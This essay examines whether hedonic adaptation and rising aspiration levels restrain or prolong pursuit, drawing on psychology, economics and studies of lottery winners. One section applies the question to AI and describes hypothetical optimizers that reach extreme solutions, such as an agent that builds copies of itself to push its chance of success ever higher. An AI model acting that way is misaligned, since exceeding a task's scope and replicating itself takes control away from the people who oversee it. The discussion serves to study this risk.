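# Hedonic adaptation and shifting aspiration levels: do they limit pursuit or drive it further?

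## How standards that adjust themselves could limit pursuit or prolong it

Hedonic adaptation is the gradual fading of the pleasure or distress that a lasting change in circumstances brings. People get used to a higher salary or a bigger home, and many then raise their standard for what counts as decent. Psychologists have studied such shifting standards since at least the 1940s, and economists later used them to explain why people in rich countries did not seem to grow happier as they grew richer. The same process bears on whether an artificial intelligence that learns its values from experience will push them to extremes, or whether something in the learning will restrain them.

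Suppose a woman's income rises from 100 to 150 (in any unit) when she leaves university for her first job. She replaces the rusty compact car she drove as a student with a new sedan, an example from *Does More Money Buy You More Happiness?* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007). She loves the car at first, but after a few months she is used to it. What she counts as enough may also rise, so that an income of 100, which she used to live on comfortably, now looks like hardship. She may work harder for the next raise, less hard, or as hard as before. How good the income feels, what counts as enough and how hard she strives are separate matters, and it is easy to mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

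### Having had enough and getting used to it

Satiation occurs when a person has had enough of a good and so values more of it less. A rich dinner appeals less after a heavy lunch, but the effect wears off by the next day. Habituation is slower. Repeated consumption raises the level a person treats as normal, and only what exceeds that level feels like a gain. Both make the next helping less pleasurable, so people confuse them, but satiation reduces the desire for more while habituation increases it.

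Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, built a model that contains both. Suppose that one unit of some good, say an evening at the opera, gives a newcomer pleasure of strength 1, and that she would pay 1 for it. With a satiation level of 0.5 left over from earlier evenings, another one brings her only 0.52, and she would pay only 0.52. Now remove the satiation and give her a habituation level of 0.5 instead. The evening brings 0.71, so the pleasure has faded here as well, yet the price she would pay has gone up to 2.30. The reason is that staying at home now hurts. Without the opera she falls below what she is used to, which in the model feels like −1.59, and she pays both to get the pleasure and to escape the pain. Part of the jump comes from an assumption that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, but even with equal weights the price would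 be 1.41, still above the newcomer's. (The effect has a limit. Once the habitual level runs far ahead of what one more unit can supply, the price drops again.)

Each process is stronger for some goods than for others. Baucells and Sarin quote Adam Smith, who thought that the size of the stomach limits the desire for food, while the desire for fine houses, dress and furniture "seems to have no limit or certain boundary." They class food, sleep and friendship as basic goods, to which people adapt little.

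An aspiration level is the result that a person or agent counts as good enough; below it, the agent is dissatisfied. It differs from a forecast. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *A Cognitive Model of Individual Well-Being*, describe a man who sees a colleague take home a bigger pay check every two weeks. He can predict his own next check accurately, but he is still discontented because he expects less than the amount that would content him.

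Satisficing, a term from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, means searching until an option meets the aspiration level and then stopping. Following this rule doesn't guarantee that a person will feel satisfied. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that someone may stop searching because she knows nothing better is available, and still be unhappy.

### The simplest model

Let x be the outcome, here income, and a the aspiration level. Satisfaction is the gap between them:

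S = x − a

After each period the aspiration level moves part of the way towards the outcome:

a(next) = a + λ(x − a)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast standards adjust. At λ = 0 they never move, and at λ = 1 this period's standard is last period's income. Baucells and Sarin use the same rule for their habituation level, with α in place of λ. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the woman starts with an aspiration of 100, her old income. In the first period on the new salary, she is 50 above her aspiration. The aspiration then rises to 125, which shrinks the gap to 25, and next to 137.5, which shrinks it to 12.5. By then most of the satisfaction has gone, though her income has not changed since the raise.

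Real aspirations depend on more than a person's own past. In their paper on money, Baucells and Sarin also include a peer group's consumption. If the two influences weigh the same, someone who is used to 6 units and whose peers consume 10 feels neutral at 8. If she keeps consuming 6, she stays 2 short, however long she has to adapt. Two studies offer evidence for this part of the model. Stutzer (2003), in *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, found in a survey of Swiss residents that people in richer communities had higher income aspirations, and that the effect was larger among those who mixed with their neighbours. In a laboratory experiment by McBride (2006), social comparisons and expectations both affected subjects' reported satisfaction. The two-line version leaves all this out, but it is enough to show where the disagreement lies.

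### Brake or spur

On one reading of the model, adaptation limits pursuit. The woman's raise gives her 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on, which will never total more than 100 however long she keeps the job. If her standards had stayed fixed, she would have gained 50 every period. Suppose the job also demands longer hours, which take away the equivalent of 10 each period. By the fourth period, the raise gives her only 6.25, which is less than the hours take away. A person who foresaw this would have little reason to give up her evenings for a higher salary, and even less to give up everything else for an enormous one.

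On the other reading, adaptation drives pursuit further. If the woman wants to go on feeling as she did in the first period, her income has to keep rising by 25 every period, to 175, then 200, then 225, and so on indefinitely. Going back is also hard, because if she returned to her old income in the fourth period, it would be 43.75 below her new standard. This is the idea behind the hedonic treadmill, the claim that adaptation returns people to about the same happiness however much they gain. Stutzer presents adaptation and social comparison as forces that together "make people strive for ever higher aspirations."

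Both readings fit the equations, because the equations have no term for effort. They determine how satisfied the woman is at each income, but not what she does about it, so the same λ is consistent with three kinds of behavior. If she satisfices, she stops at 150 for good, because her income never falls below her aspiration and she is neutral, not discontented, when the gap shrinks to zero. If she acts to keep her pleasure at its initial level, she pursues higher incomes indefinitely. If she weighs all the future satisfaction against the hours the job requires, she may turn it down.

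Adaptation also limits pursuit less than it first appears to. Satisfaction from a raise of 500 fades at the same rate as satisfaction from a raise of 50, but the larger raise still brings ten times as much in total, so adaptation alone does not make a huge gain less attractive than a modest one. She holds back because of what she must give up to get it, and that differs from one agent to another. Adaptation prolongs pursuit only if a person is not content with feeling neutral, and that condition is not part of the model either.

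Some theories do add a rule for effort. In 1958 James March and Simon described how dissatisfaction sets off a search for something better, and Martin (2022), in *The March - Simon - Model of Adaptive Motivated Behavior*, turned their account into equations. In his model, a person searches harder the further her satisfaction falls short of the satisfaction she desires. Searching raises her reward, high rewards are harder to sustain, and her aspirations follow her reward while drifting a little above it. With the default settings of Martin's program, reward settles at 1.5 and aspiration at 2.0, so she stays dissatisfied and keeps searching forever while her reward stays the same. Endless striving therefore doesn't have to produce extreme outcomes, but it can. The formula printed beside the program has a plus where the program has a minus, and with the plus, both reward and aspiration climb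 without limit.

Experiments are needed to find out which rule people follow, because intuition is a poor guide. In the experiments reported in *Aspiration Levels and Exploration Exploitation*, subjects chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Those assigned a high target stuck more to options they already knew than those assigned a moderate one, and when they did explore, they explored more narrowly. These results contradict the intuition that a demanding target makes people search more widely.

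Much of the evidence cited for the idea that rising aspirations spur further pursuit concerns feelings. Stutzer's data show that aspirations rise with income and that, at a given income, people with higher aspirations are less satisfied with their lives. He took the premise that people then strive for more from earlier theory. Average household income in his survey was 5,653 francs a month, while the income that respondents called sufficient averaged 4,422. Taken at face value, the average household already had more than enough, which is slightly puzzling if people keep striving for more, though Stutzer grants that the question may not capture their real aspirations.

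### Edge instantiation, and why people count as evidence

Unbounded pursuit means seeking more of something no matter how much one already has. It may lead an ordinary person to work long hours and buy a large house. Some researchers expect much worse consequences from a powerful AI system, even one that isn't greedy.

A strong optimizer is a system that searches a great many options for the one with the highest score. Edge instantiation is its tendency to meet a stated goal through an extreme solution that its designers did not want. The article *Edge instantiation* describes how Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI safety, proposed giving AI systems the goal of making people smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the subject, replied that such a system would fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces. The goal rewards the number of smiles regardless of their size,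 and smaller smiles leave room for more of them, so the best-scoring plan makes each one as small as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values.

The article explains why building an "enough" into a goal may fail to limit pursuit. Suppose an agent gets a score of 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Extra water can't raise the score above 1, but an agent that maximizes its expected score can still raise the chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, for instance by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong. Its effort therefore has no upper limit even though the goal does, and the woman's case showed the same gap between what counts as enough and how hard she strives.

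A related difficulty arises when an agent wants more than one thing. *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contrasts oxygen with wealth. A diver whose equipment fails will fight for air, but she stops thinking about it once she has enough. Few people treat money that way, and a person who has both kinds of want will keep pursuing the one that has no limit. The supplement concludes that an AI with many complicated preferences will likewise keep going if even one of them can never be satisfied. The logic is sound, but how much such a preference would matter in practice depends on how strongly it drives behaviour and what else the system cares about. On this point, the argument relies on the agent being a thorough maximizer.

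People are relevant to the argument because they may be a case of learned values that did not turn out this way. The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner hold that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that form through reward and become active in particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the AI safety research centre CHAI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to visit the friend. With repetition, these thoughts become something like valuing friendship. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* adds that the reward circuits are inborn and help to train the values, but the values are not the same as the reward. For example, someone who learned to love her friends through their smiles does not usually try to produce as many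 smiles as possible.

If that account is right, learning from reward need not lead to extreme pursuit. But the inference from people to machines has two weak points. Most people have never had the means to pursue anything to an extreme, so their moderation may reflect their limited power more than their values. Their moderation may also come from mechanisms specific to animals, such as fullness after eating or the fading of pleasure, which a trained AI system might lack. Hedonic adaptation may be one such mechanism, if it restrains people at all.

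### Reward, policy and prediction error

Three terms from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error, make the comparison more precise. Reward is the number that scores an outcome, and the agent learns from it but doesn't have to feel or want it.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation. Training changes the policy, which then produces the agent's behaviour after training ends.

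A prediction error is the reward received plus the reward now expected to follow, minus the reward expected before. If an agent expects 100 and gets 150, with no more reward to come, the error is 50. Many learning methods then move the expectation part of the way towards the result. If the expectation moves halfway each time and the reward stays at 150, the next errors are 25, 12.5 and so on.

The numbers and arithmetic are the same as in the woman's case, but their meaning differs because an expectation is a forecast and an aspiration is a standard. Golman and Loewenstein (2012) include the two separately in their model of choice. Gilboa and Schmeidler's example of an underpaid man shows why: his pay check is exactly what he expected, but far less than would content him. Nor does a prediction error of zero make an agent stop. In a method that learns only from such errors, a zero error leaves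 the policy unchanged, so the agent keeps doing what it has learned to do.

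## How repeated experience changes what feels good

The idea that people judge a salary against a moving standard grew out of research on how they judge colours and weights. The psychologist Harry Helson began developing it in the 1930s. *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) traces the idea from Helson's attempt to explain colour vision into experimental psychology and then economics.

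Helson called the neutral point the adaptation level. An object at that level seems neither heavy nor light, and a surface at that level seems neither bright nor dark. Three things enter it: the stimuli a person is judging, the background against which she meets them, and her past experience of similar stimuli. Helson combined them in a weighted geometric mean:

A = X^p × B^q × R^r, where p + q + r = 1

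X is the geometric mean of the stimuli a person is judging, B is the background, and R is the contribution of past experience. The exponents are the weights, which differ from task to task and which experimenters estimate from people's judgements. In Helson's formula for brightness, the background had three times the weight of the samples lying on it.

Suppose a man sorts parcels of about 200 grams. Everything else he handles weighs about the same, so his adaptation level is 200, and a parcel of 300 grams feels heavy. Now he has to move a toolbox of 3,200 grams between parcels. Give the parcels a weight of one half, and the background and past experience a quarter each. The background is 16 times as heavy as before, and the fourth root of 16 is 2, so his adaptation level doubles to 400. The parcel of 300 grams now feels light. (An arithmetic mean with the same weights would have risen to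 950, so the geometric mean already restrains the influence of extremes. It may not restrain it enough. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, cite experiments in which very heavy or very light weights shifted judgements less than Helson's theory predicts.)

The psychologist S. S. Stevens objected in 1958 that some of Helson's evidence concerned how people use words, not what they feel. A man who calls the same parcel "heavy" on Monday and "light" on Tuesday may feel the same pull on his arm both days. This is scale recalibration, and it is just as much of a problem when people rate their happiness. Behaviour offers a partial check. In a study that Frederick and Loewenstein describe, veterans put a finger in hot water. Those with more severe past injuries took 10.1 seconds to call it painful, against 4.7 seconds for the others, and kept the finger in for 58 seconds, against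 27. This suggests they felt less pain, although they may just have thought they should put up with more.

### The hedonic treadmill

In *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*, the psychologists Brickman and Campbell (1971) applied Helson's theory to happiness, so that experiences please a person when they are above her adaptation level and displease her when they are below it. According to *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018), Brickman and Campbell also widened the comparison beyond past experience, so that a worker judges her salary against her earlier salaries, how the rest of her life is going and, especially, what similar people earn. Each gain raises the standard, so people constantly need new gains, a pattern Brickman and Campbell called a hedonic treadmill.

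Helson's formula ignores when each experience happened, so last week's dinner counts as much as last year's. Later models replaced it with the rule from the previous section, in which the level moves part of the way towards the latest outcome. Frederick and Loewenstein give an example in which the outcomes could be the number of encyclopedias a salesman sells each day. His level moves halfway towards each day's sales, and his feeling equals sales minus the level.

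| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptation level | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Feeling | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

He sells five on Tuesday and is pleased. He sells five on Friday and is disappointed, because Wednesday's twelve have raised his standard.

Each day the level changes by half of that day's feeling, so the week's feelings add up to 4.25, twice the level's rise from 3 on the first Monday to 5.125 on the next. In this model, then, a person can have more pleasure than displeasure over her life only if her level ends higher than it began. If sales fall back to 3 for good, the salesman's disappointments as his level falls will cancel all the pleasure he gained. This fits Brickman and Campbell's remark that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood",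 since such a person starts with a low level.

Adaptation only partly explains why people keep striving. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) argue in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* that people continue because they wrongly believe greater happiness lies just beyond the next goal.

The neutral point is also a questionable place for people to end up. Diener and colleagues report that about three quarters of the samples in one review had more positive than negative emotion on balance. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest a simple repair, which is to add a constant for how good an experience is in itself:

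feeling = c + f(outcome − adaptation level)

The constant c is large for pizza, so an average pizza is still enjoyable, but it is small for exam marks, so a grade slightly below the usual one spoils the day. This matters for pursuit because a person who has fully adapted to something with a large c still enjoys it and has less reason to look for more.

### A remembered peak

Habituation to a new state and contrast with a past peak both make ordinary things less pleasant. Brickman and two colleagues used both as explanations in a 1978 study of lottery winners. The two effects differ in how long they last. The level a person is used to falls as well as rises with her circumstances, so if she loses a high salary, the pain should fade as she gets used to the lower one. Contrast with a remembered peak can hurt for decades. Frederick and Loewenstein imagine someone whose single encounter with "Mr.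 or Ms. Perfect" spoils every later romance, even after ten years of lesser ones. If the person's standard were a weighted average of past experiences, that encounter would have little effect by then.

The psychologist Allen Parducci read the memoirs of Russians who had lost their wealth when they fled the 1917 revolution. They seem to have felt poor for the rest of their lives because they kept comparing what they had with what they had once owned. Memoirs are weak evidence, since people who got over their losses may have written about something else. But these fit Parducci's theory that people judge an outcome partly by where it falls between the worst and best they have in mind, and partly by how it ranks among all the outcomes they have in mind. If a salesman earns $0, $95, $100 and $100 on four days and $90 on the fifth, the $90 is good by position, because it is far above the midpoint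 of $50, but bad by rank, because he earned more on most of the other days. A lost fortune stays at the top of the range for as long as a person considers it comparable to what they have now.

People don't treat all their past experiences as comparable. A Christmas bonus probably doesn't make January's salary disappointing, even though the bonus is large and recent. A person may also have more than one standard of comparison at once. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a woman who earned $20,000 for six years and $50,000 for two, then took a job paying $40,000. They think she is more likely to compare her salary sometimes with the $20,000 and sometimes with the $50,000 than with a single standard in between.

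Contrast and habituation should affect striving differently. An exile who wants his estate back has a fixed target, even if it is unrealistic, so he could in principle reach it and stop. Habituation instead moves the target after every success.

### Moving the neutral point or dulling the response

Pleasure can also fade without any change in the standard. Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish a shift in the adaptation level from desensitization, which weakens a person's response to everything on the scale. Both make a constant situation feel less intense, but they have opposite effects on how much a person cares about the next change.

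Suppose a prisoner in a seven-foot cell might be able to get a nine-foot one. The strength of his feelings grows with the square root of the distance from his neutral point, and before his arrest he was used to 100 feet of space. At first the small cell feels like −9.64 and the larger one like −9.54. Both are awful, and the difference of 0.10 is hardly worth an effort. Once he has adapted, so that seven feet is neutral, the small cell feels like 0 and the larger one like +1.41. He is less miserable and has far more reason to try for the larger cell. If he had instead become desensitized, with his responses halved in strength, he would also be less miserable, but the difference between the cells would have shrunk to 0.05. Frederick and Loewenstein describe desensitized people as jaded and usually unmotivated to make any kind of change.

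The increase in sensitivity depends on the shape of the curve, which is steepest near the neutral point. In the simple model, where feeling is outcome minus standard, two extra feet add 2 to the feeling both before and after the shift. So a moving neutral point at least preserves the motive for further improvement, and with a curve like this one it strengthens that motive. Of the two processes, only desensitization seems to limit pursuit, and it would make people indifferent to losses as well as gains.

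Expectations can move the neutral point too. Prisoners often find the last days of a sentence the most frustrating, and escape attempts are common near the end, presumably because prisoners are already comparing the cell with freedom.

Many people adapt in ways that fit neither description. Someone who can no longer walk may take up Scrabble in place of tennis. She now cares about something else, but her sense of what is neutral need not have changed. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues from such cases that social scientists have likened hedonic adaptation too closely to sensory adaptation. If that is right, part of what looks like a fading response may be a change in what a person values.

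### Opponent processes and tolerance

*An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (Solomon and Corbit, 1974) explained fading pleasure by proposing that a strong pleasure or distress automatically sets off an opposite process in the nervous system, and that what a person feels is the difference between the two. The opposing process starts late and outlasts its cause. A new pleasure therefore peaks, declines to a steady level and, when its source disappears, gives way to an unpleasant state that slowly passes.

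Repetition strengthens the opposing process. Suppose a drug produces a primary pleasure of 10 and, in a new user, an opposing reaction of 2. She feels +8 while the drug works and −2 when it wears off. After many doses the opposing reaction has grown to 9, so she feels +1 during the dose and −9 afterwards. Her weaker response to the drug is tolerance, and the −9 is withdrawal. The neutral point has not moved, which Luhmann and Intelisano identify as a basic difference from Helson's theory.

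The clearest measurements come from dogs that received ten-second electric shocks. During the first few shocks their hearts sped up, in some dogs by 150 beats a minute, and when the shock ended the rate dropped 20 or 30 beats below normal for up to a minute. After several sessions the shocks barely raised the rate, but the drop afterwards had grown, sometimes to more than 50 beats below normal, and recovery took two to five minutes. The dogs' behaviour on release also changed, from creeping about warily to jumping up on people and wagging their tails.

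Solomon and Corbit's theory explains why people may keep pursuing something after its pleasure fades. They describe long-term opiate users who no longer get the rush that attracted them, yet crave the drug more than ever because another dose is the quickest way to end the withdrawal. Whether such a cycle develops depends on how long the after-effect lasts. A dog that has eaten one M&M stares at the experimenter's hand for 15 to 30 seconds, then loses interest and walks away. With opiates, the after-effect can last for months.

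In a later article, *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, Solomon (1980) argued that most acquired motives, including love and the needs for achievement and power, follow the laws of addiction. He gave a bottle to newborn babies who were probably not hungry and took it away after a minute. They cried for several minutes, though they would have kept sleeping if he had left them alone. This shows that a pleasure can create a want where there was none, but not that ambition works like drug addiction. For the broader claim, Solomon relied heavily on examples that he and his students had collected, which can illustrate a pattern but provide little evidence of how common it is.

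In studies by Shepard Siegel and colleagues, which Frederick and Loewenstein summarise, rats became tolerant to heroin doses that would once have killed them, but the same dose was often fatal when given at an unexpected time or in a new place. The rats' tolerance therefore depended at least partly on cues that the drug was coming. This complicates Solomon's view that the opposing process could grow through repetition alone, without learned associations.

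### Happiness and prediction errors

Learning to expect a reward has a similar effect on some brain cells. In the 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and colleagues gave monkeys drops of juice while recording from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. The neurons' firing roughly tracked prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. They fired when the juice was a surprise. Once a light regularly came before the juice, they fired at the light instead of the juice, and their firing dipped if the juice failed to arrive.

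Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, tested whether people's moods follow the same quantity. In a brain scanner, 26 people made 150 choices between a certain sum of money and a gamble, and every two or three choices they rated how happy they were at that moment. The model that fitted best was:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j)

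Each sum runs over the trials j up to the present one, t. CR is the guaranteed amount, if the person chose it. If the person gambled instead, EV is the average payoff of the gamble and RPE is the prediction error, the actual payoff minus EV. γ sets how quickly events lose their influence. It averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had 8 per cent of the effect of a pound won just now.

A gamble with equal chances of £2 and nothing has an average payoff of £1. Choosing it lifts a person's mood a little because w₂, the weight on the average payoff, is positive. If she wins, the prediction error is +1 and her mood rises further. If she loses, the error is −1, and because w₃, the weight on prediction errors, is larger than w₂, she is less happy than if she had never been offered the gamble.

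The participants started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not rise. It went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a drop that could easily be chance. The pattern held in a smartphone version with 18,420 people. Rutledge and colleagues conclude that momentary happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected, and they connect this with the hedonic treadmill.

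The equation does not produce adaptation, however. If a person takes a certain £1 on every trial, the first sum climbs to about 2.56 and stays there, so she remains happier than someone who gets nothing. Her pleasure does not fade, because nothing in the model makes her come to expect the pound. The model produces adaptation only if one adds the assumption that expectations catch up with experience, as Rutledge and colleagues suggest they would if rewards kept changing. Their experiment, which showed participants the odds on screen, did not test this assumption. It also measured moods over minutes, and a mood can pass quickly without any change in what a person counts as a good life.

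### Learning what is better, not how good it is

Experiments reviewed in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (Bavard and Palminteri, 2023) indicate that people, other mammals, birds and insects value an option partly according to what else is available. To find the exact rule, Bavard and Palminteri had participants learn by trial and error which symbols paid best. Average payoffs ranged from 14 to 50 points in some sets of symbols and from 14 to 86 in others. Participants then chose between symbols from different sets, with no further feedback.

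One candidate was the range rule, a descendant of Parducci's idea:

learned value = (reward − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This rule gives a value of 1 to both the 50-point symbol from the narrow set and the 86-point symbol from the wide set. A learner who stored only these values would be indifferent between the two symbols and would often choose the 50-point one, losing 36 points. A rival rule divides each reward by the sum of all the rewards in its set, so a symbol loses value whenever the set gains another option. The results of eight experiments with 500 people in total supported the range rule and counted against division by the sum, although the scale was somewhat nonlinear between its ends. Researchers have since looked for similar relative values in language models.

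A range rule caps learned value at 1, however large the payoff. This doesn't set a fixed limit on pursuit, because the payoff needed to reach 1 rises when a better option joins the set. If a symbol worth 158 points is added to the wide set, it takes the value of 1, and the 86-point symbol drops to 0.5. A person who was content with 86 points then has a reason to switch, but only after encountering the better option. The rule doesn't predict whether people will go looking for it.

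### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found evidence that the brain handles liking a reward and wanting it partly separately, which complicates the assumption so far that people pursue what gives them pleasure, or at least relief. Liking is the pleasure of a reward when it arrives, and wanting is the pull that the reward, or a cue for it, exerts on behaviour. Berridge measured liking in rats by their facial expressions, because rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do.

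Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain stop seeking food and will starve unless fed, yet they still lick their lips when they taste sugar. Mice bred to have unusually high dopamine levels run faster towards a sweet reward but show no more pleasure in eating it. Dopamine therefore seems to matter more for wanting than for liking. Rutledge and colleagues found that activity in a dopamine-rich brain area went along with later happiness ratings. This does not contradict the animal findings, because when they tested whether that activity accounted for the effect of rewards on happiness, the result was not significant.

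Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson used the distinction between wanting and liking to explain addiction. They proposed that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive, so that the sight of a syringe can set off a strong craving in someone who no longer enjoys the drug much. Solomon and Corbit had also described faded euphoria alongside intense craving, but they attributed the craving to withdrawal. Berridge and Robinson proposed that craving can return after withdrawal has ended, which would help explain why people relapse after months without the drug.

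In most pursuits, unlike addictions, wanting usually falls when enjoyment does. A person who gets bored with opera generally stops buying tickets. But wanting can continue after enjoyment fades, so the loss of pleasure limits pursuit only if wanting weakens too, as it does in satiation.

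## What happened to lottery winners and people who were paralysed

Adaptation can restrain or prolong pursuit only if people get used to lasting changes. The study most often cited to show that they do is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978). It predicted that a win would raise happiness less than people imagine, because winners would get used to it and would compare other events with the peak of winning.

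### The 1978 study

The researchers compared lottery winners, paralysed accident victims and a control group. The winners had each won $50,000 or more in the Illinois State Lottery, and the controls lived in roughly the same parts of the city as the winners. The accident victims, 11 with paraplegia and 18 with quadriplegia, were full-time patients at a rehabilitation institute. The World Database of Happiness, in *Study Brickman et al. (1978)*, lists how many people in each group did not take part and how the interviews were done.

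| Group | People | Did not take part | Interview | Present happiness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 22 | 48% | By phone | 4.00 |
| Controls | 22 | 41% | By phone | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 29 | 15% | Face to face | 2.96 |

The winners were not significantly happier than the controls, and they took significantly less pleasure in a series of mundane events. They rated the win as highly positive, and the victims rated the accident as highly negative, though both ratings were less extreme than one might have expected. The victims did not enjoy small things more than other people did, as they should have if contrast worked the same way in both directions. They idealised their past, which did not make them happier in the present.

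A second study tested two other explanations for the winners' results. People who buy lottery tickets might already have enjoyed everyday life less, or an interview that mentioned the lottery might have made everyday life seem dull by comparison. Brickman and colleagues found that neither explained the results.

With only 22 people in a group, though, chance can produce or hide large differences. Diener and colleagues calculated from the original data that the gap between victims and controls was about 0.75 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people in a group typically differ from its average.) The winners' lead over the controls was about 0.16 standard deviations, with a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.6. The true effect of winning could have been anything from a moderate loss of happiness to a gain about as large as the gap between the victims and the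 controls. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a researcher would need nearly 400 people in each group.

Even with a larger sample, a single interview can't show whether happiness changed or whether the change faded. Researchers would need to question the same people before the event, soon after it and long after it. The accident victims were also still in rehabilitation, so researchers can learn little from their answers about how they would feel after years of living at home with the injury.

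The winners and controls also differed in education. Kim and Oswald (2020), in *Happy lottery winners and LT bias*, point out that 32 per cent of the winners had no educational qualifications, compared with 18 per cent of the controls, and that the analysis did not adjust for this. They also suspect that the people who agreed to an interview were not typical. Nearly half of the winners did not take part, and those winners may have been more or less happy than the ones who did.

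### "Equally happy"

Many people know the study through a false version of its results. In *The surprising science of happiness*, a 2004 talk with more than 20 million views, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert said that lottery winners and paraplegics were equally happy with their lives a year after the event. He acknowledged the mistake ten years later. *How happy is a paraplegic* (Collins, 2018) quotes the correction, which gives the true averages as 4.00 for the winners and 2.96 for the paralysed group. Collins also asked where the numbers on Gilbert's slide came from, since it showed both groups at 50 on a scale reaching 70, while the study used a 5-point scale.

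Gilbert's correction still understated the difference. It described the winners and controls as only "slightly happier" than the victims, but most psychologists would call 0.75 standard deviations a large gap. The error was also much older than the talk. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB*, a 2026 book chapter on subjective well-being, traces it to an influential 1984 review, which stated that quadriplegics were no less happy than controls. Ed Diener, who wrote that review, later helped to correct the record.

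Gilbert still thinks that better studies have confirmed how powerful adaptation is. For lottery winners, most of the later evidence points the other way.

### Following winners over time

*Money and Mental Wellbeing* (Gardner and Oswald, 2006) compared lottery winners with their earlier selves, using the British Household Panel Survey, which interviews the same people every year. The sample included 137 wins of £1,000 or more. The average was about £4,300 and the median just under £2,000, so few of these prizes would have changed anyone's life. The survey measured mental strain with twelve questions on topics such as lost sleep, concentration and confidence. The answers were combined into a score from 0 to 36, with higher scores indicating more strain.

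Strain among winners of larger prizes fell by 1.22 points between two years before the win and two years after it. Over the same period, it rose by 0.18 points among people who won less than £1,000 and by 0.19 among people who won nothing. The larger prizes were associated with an improvement of about 1.4 points (standard error 0.5), or a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. For comparison, losing a husband or wife raises strain by about 5 points at first.

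The timing doesn't fit the hedonic treadmill, which predicts a burst of happiness followed by a decline. In the year of the win, strain rose by about half a point more among the winners than among everyone else, though this may have been chance, and it clearly improved only by the second year. Gardner and Oswald suggest that people save a windfall at first and that spending it helps.

The size of the effect is a little hard to believe, because it implies that a typical prize of £2,000 does more than a quarter as much good as being widowed does harm. Bigger prizes should also have helped more, but Gardner and Oswald could not find a significant relationship between prize size and improvement within the 137 wins. Small samples tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. But the estimate hardly changed when Gardner and Oswald allowed for age, sex, income, health, education and region, and Kim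 and Oswald report that Apouey and Clark obtained the same result from a larger British sample.

Two years may be too short for people to adapt. In 2016, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 people who had taken part in two Swedish lotteries between 5 and 22 years earlier. Just over 400 of them had won at least 1.5 million kronor. According to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, these large winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, and the difference remained after ten years. Most still had a significant part of the money, and many had cut their working hours.

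In the simplest model of aspirations, if people's standards closed half of the remaining gap each year, less than a thousandth of the initial satisfaction would be left after ten years. If they closed only a tenth each year, about a third would be left. The Swedish result is therefore strong evidence against fast and complete adjustment, but weaker evidence against slow adjustment.

The survey also asked how happy people were. The large winners scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey can't show that satisfaction lasts while happiness fades, because a real difference can fail to reach significance, and nobody asked these winners how happy they were in the first months, so there is no earlier score to compare with. Lindqvist suspects that people answer the happiness question according to how they feel at the moment, and the satisfaction question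 according to whether they have "what you think you can demand of life". If so, the winners' demands did not rise as much as their wealth.

*Lottery Wins and Satisfaction*, by Oswald and Winkelmann, reports that German winners also became more satisfied with their lives, and that big wins had the largest effects. An earlier analysis by the same two economists, summarised in the World Database of Happiness as *Study Oswald & Winkelmann (2008)*, covered 198 winners and compared large prizes, averaging about €31,500, with small ones, averaging about €1,700. Relative to the small winners, the large winners' satisfaction was down by 0.24 points about six months after the win, down by 0.28 a year later and up by 0.20 in the third year. These swings could be due to chance in so small a sample, but they resemble the delay in Britain.

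Some studies, including a Dutch one with a strong design, have found that winning the lottery had no significant effect on happiness. Kim and Oswald suggest that effects are hard to detect partly because researchers usually see the prizes but not what people spent on tickets. Someone who wins 1,000 dollars after buying 1,000 dollars' worth of tickets is no richer. People who buy more tickets also tend to win more, so studies that leave out ticket spending underestimate the benefit of winning.

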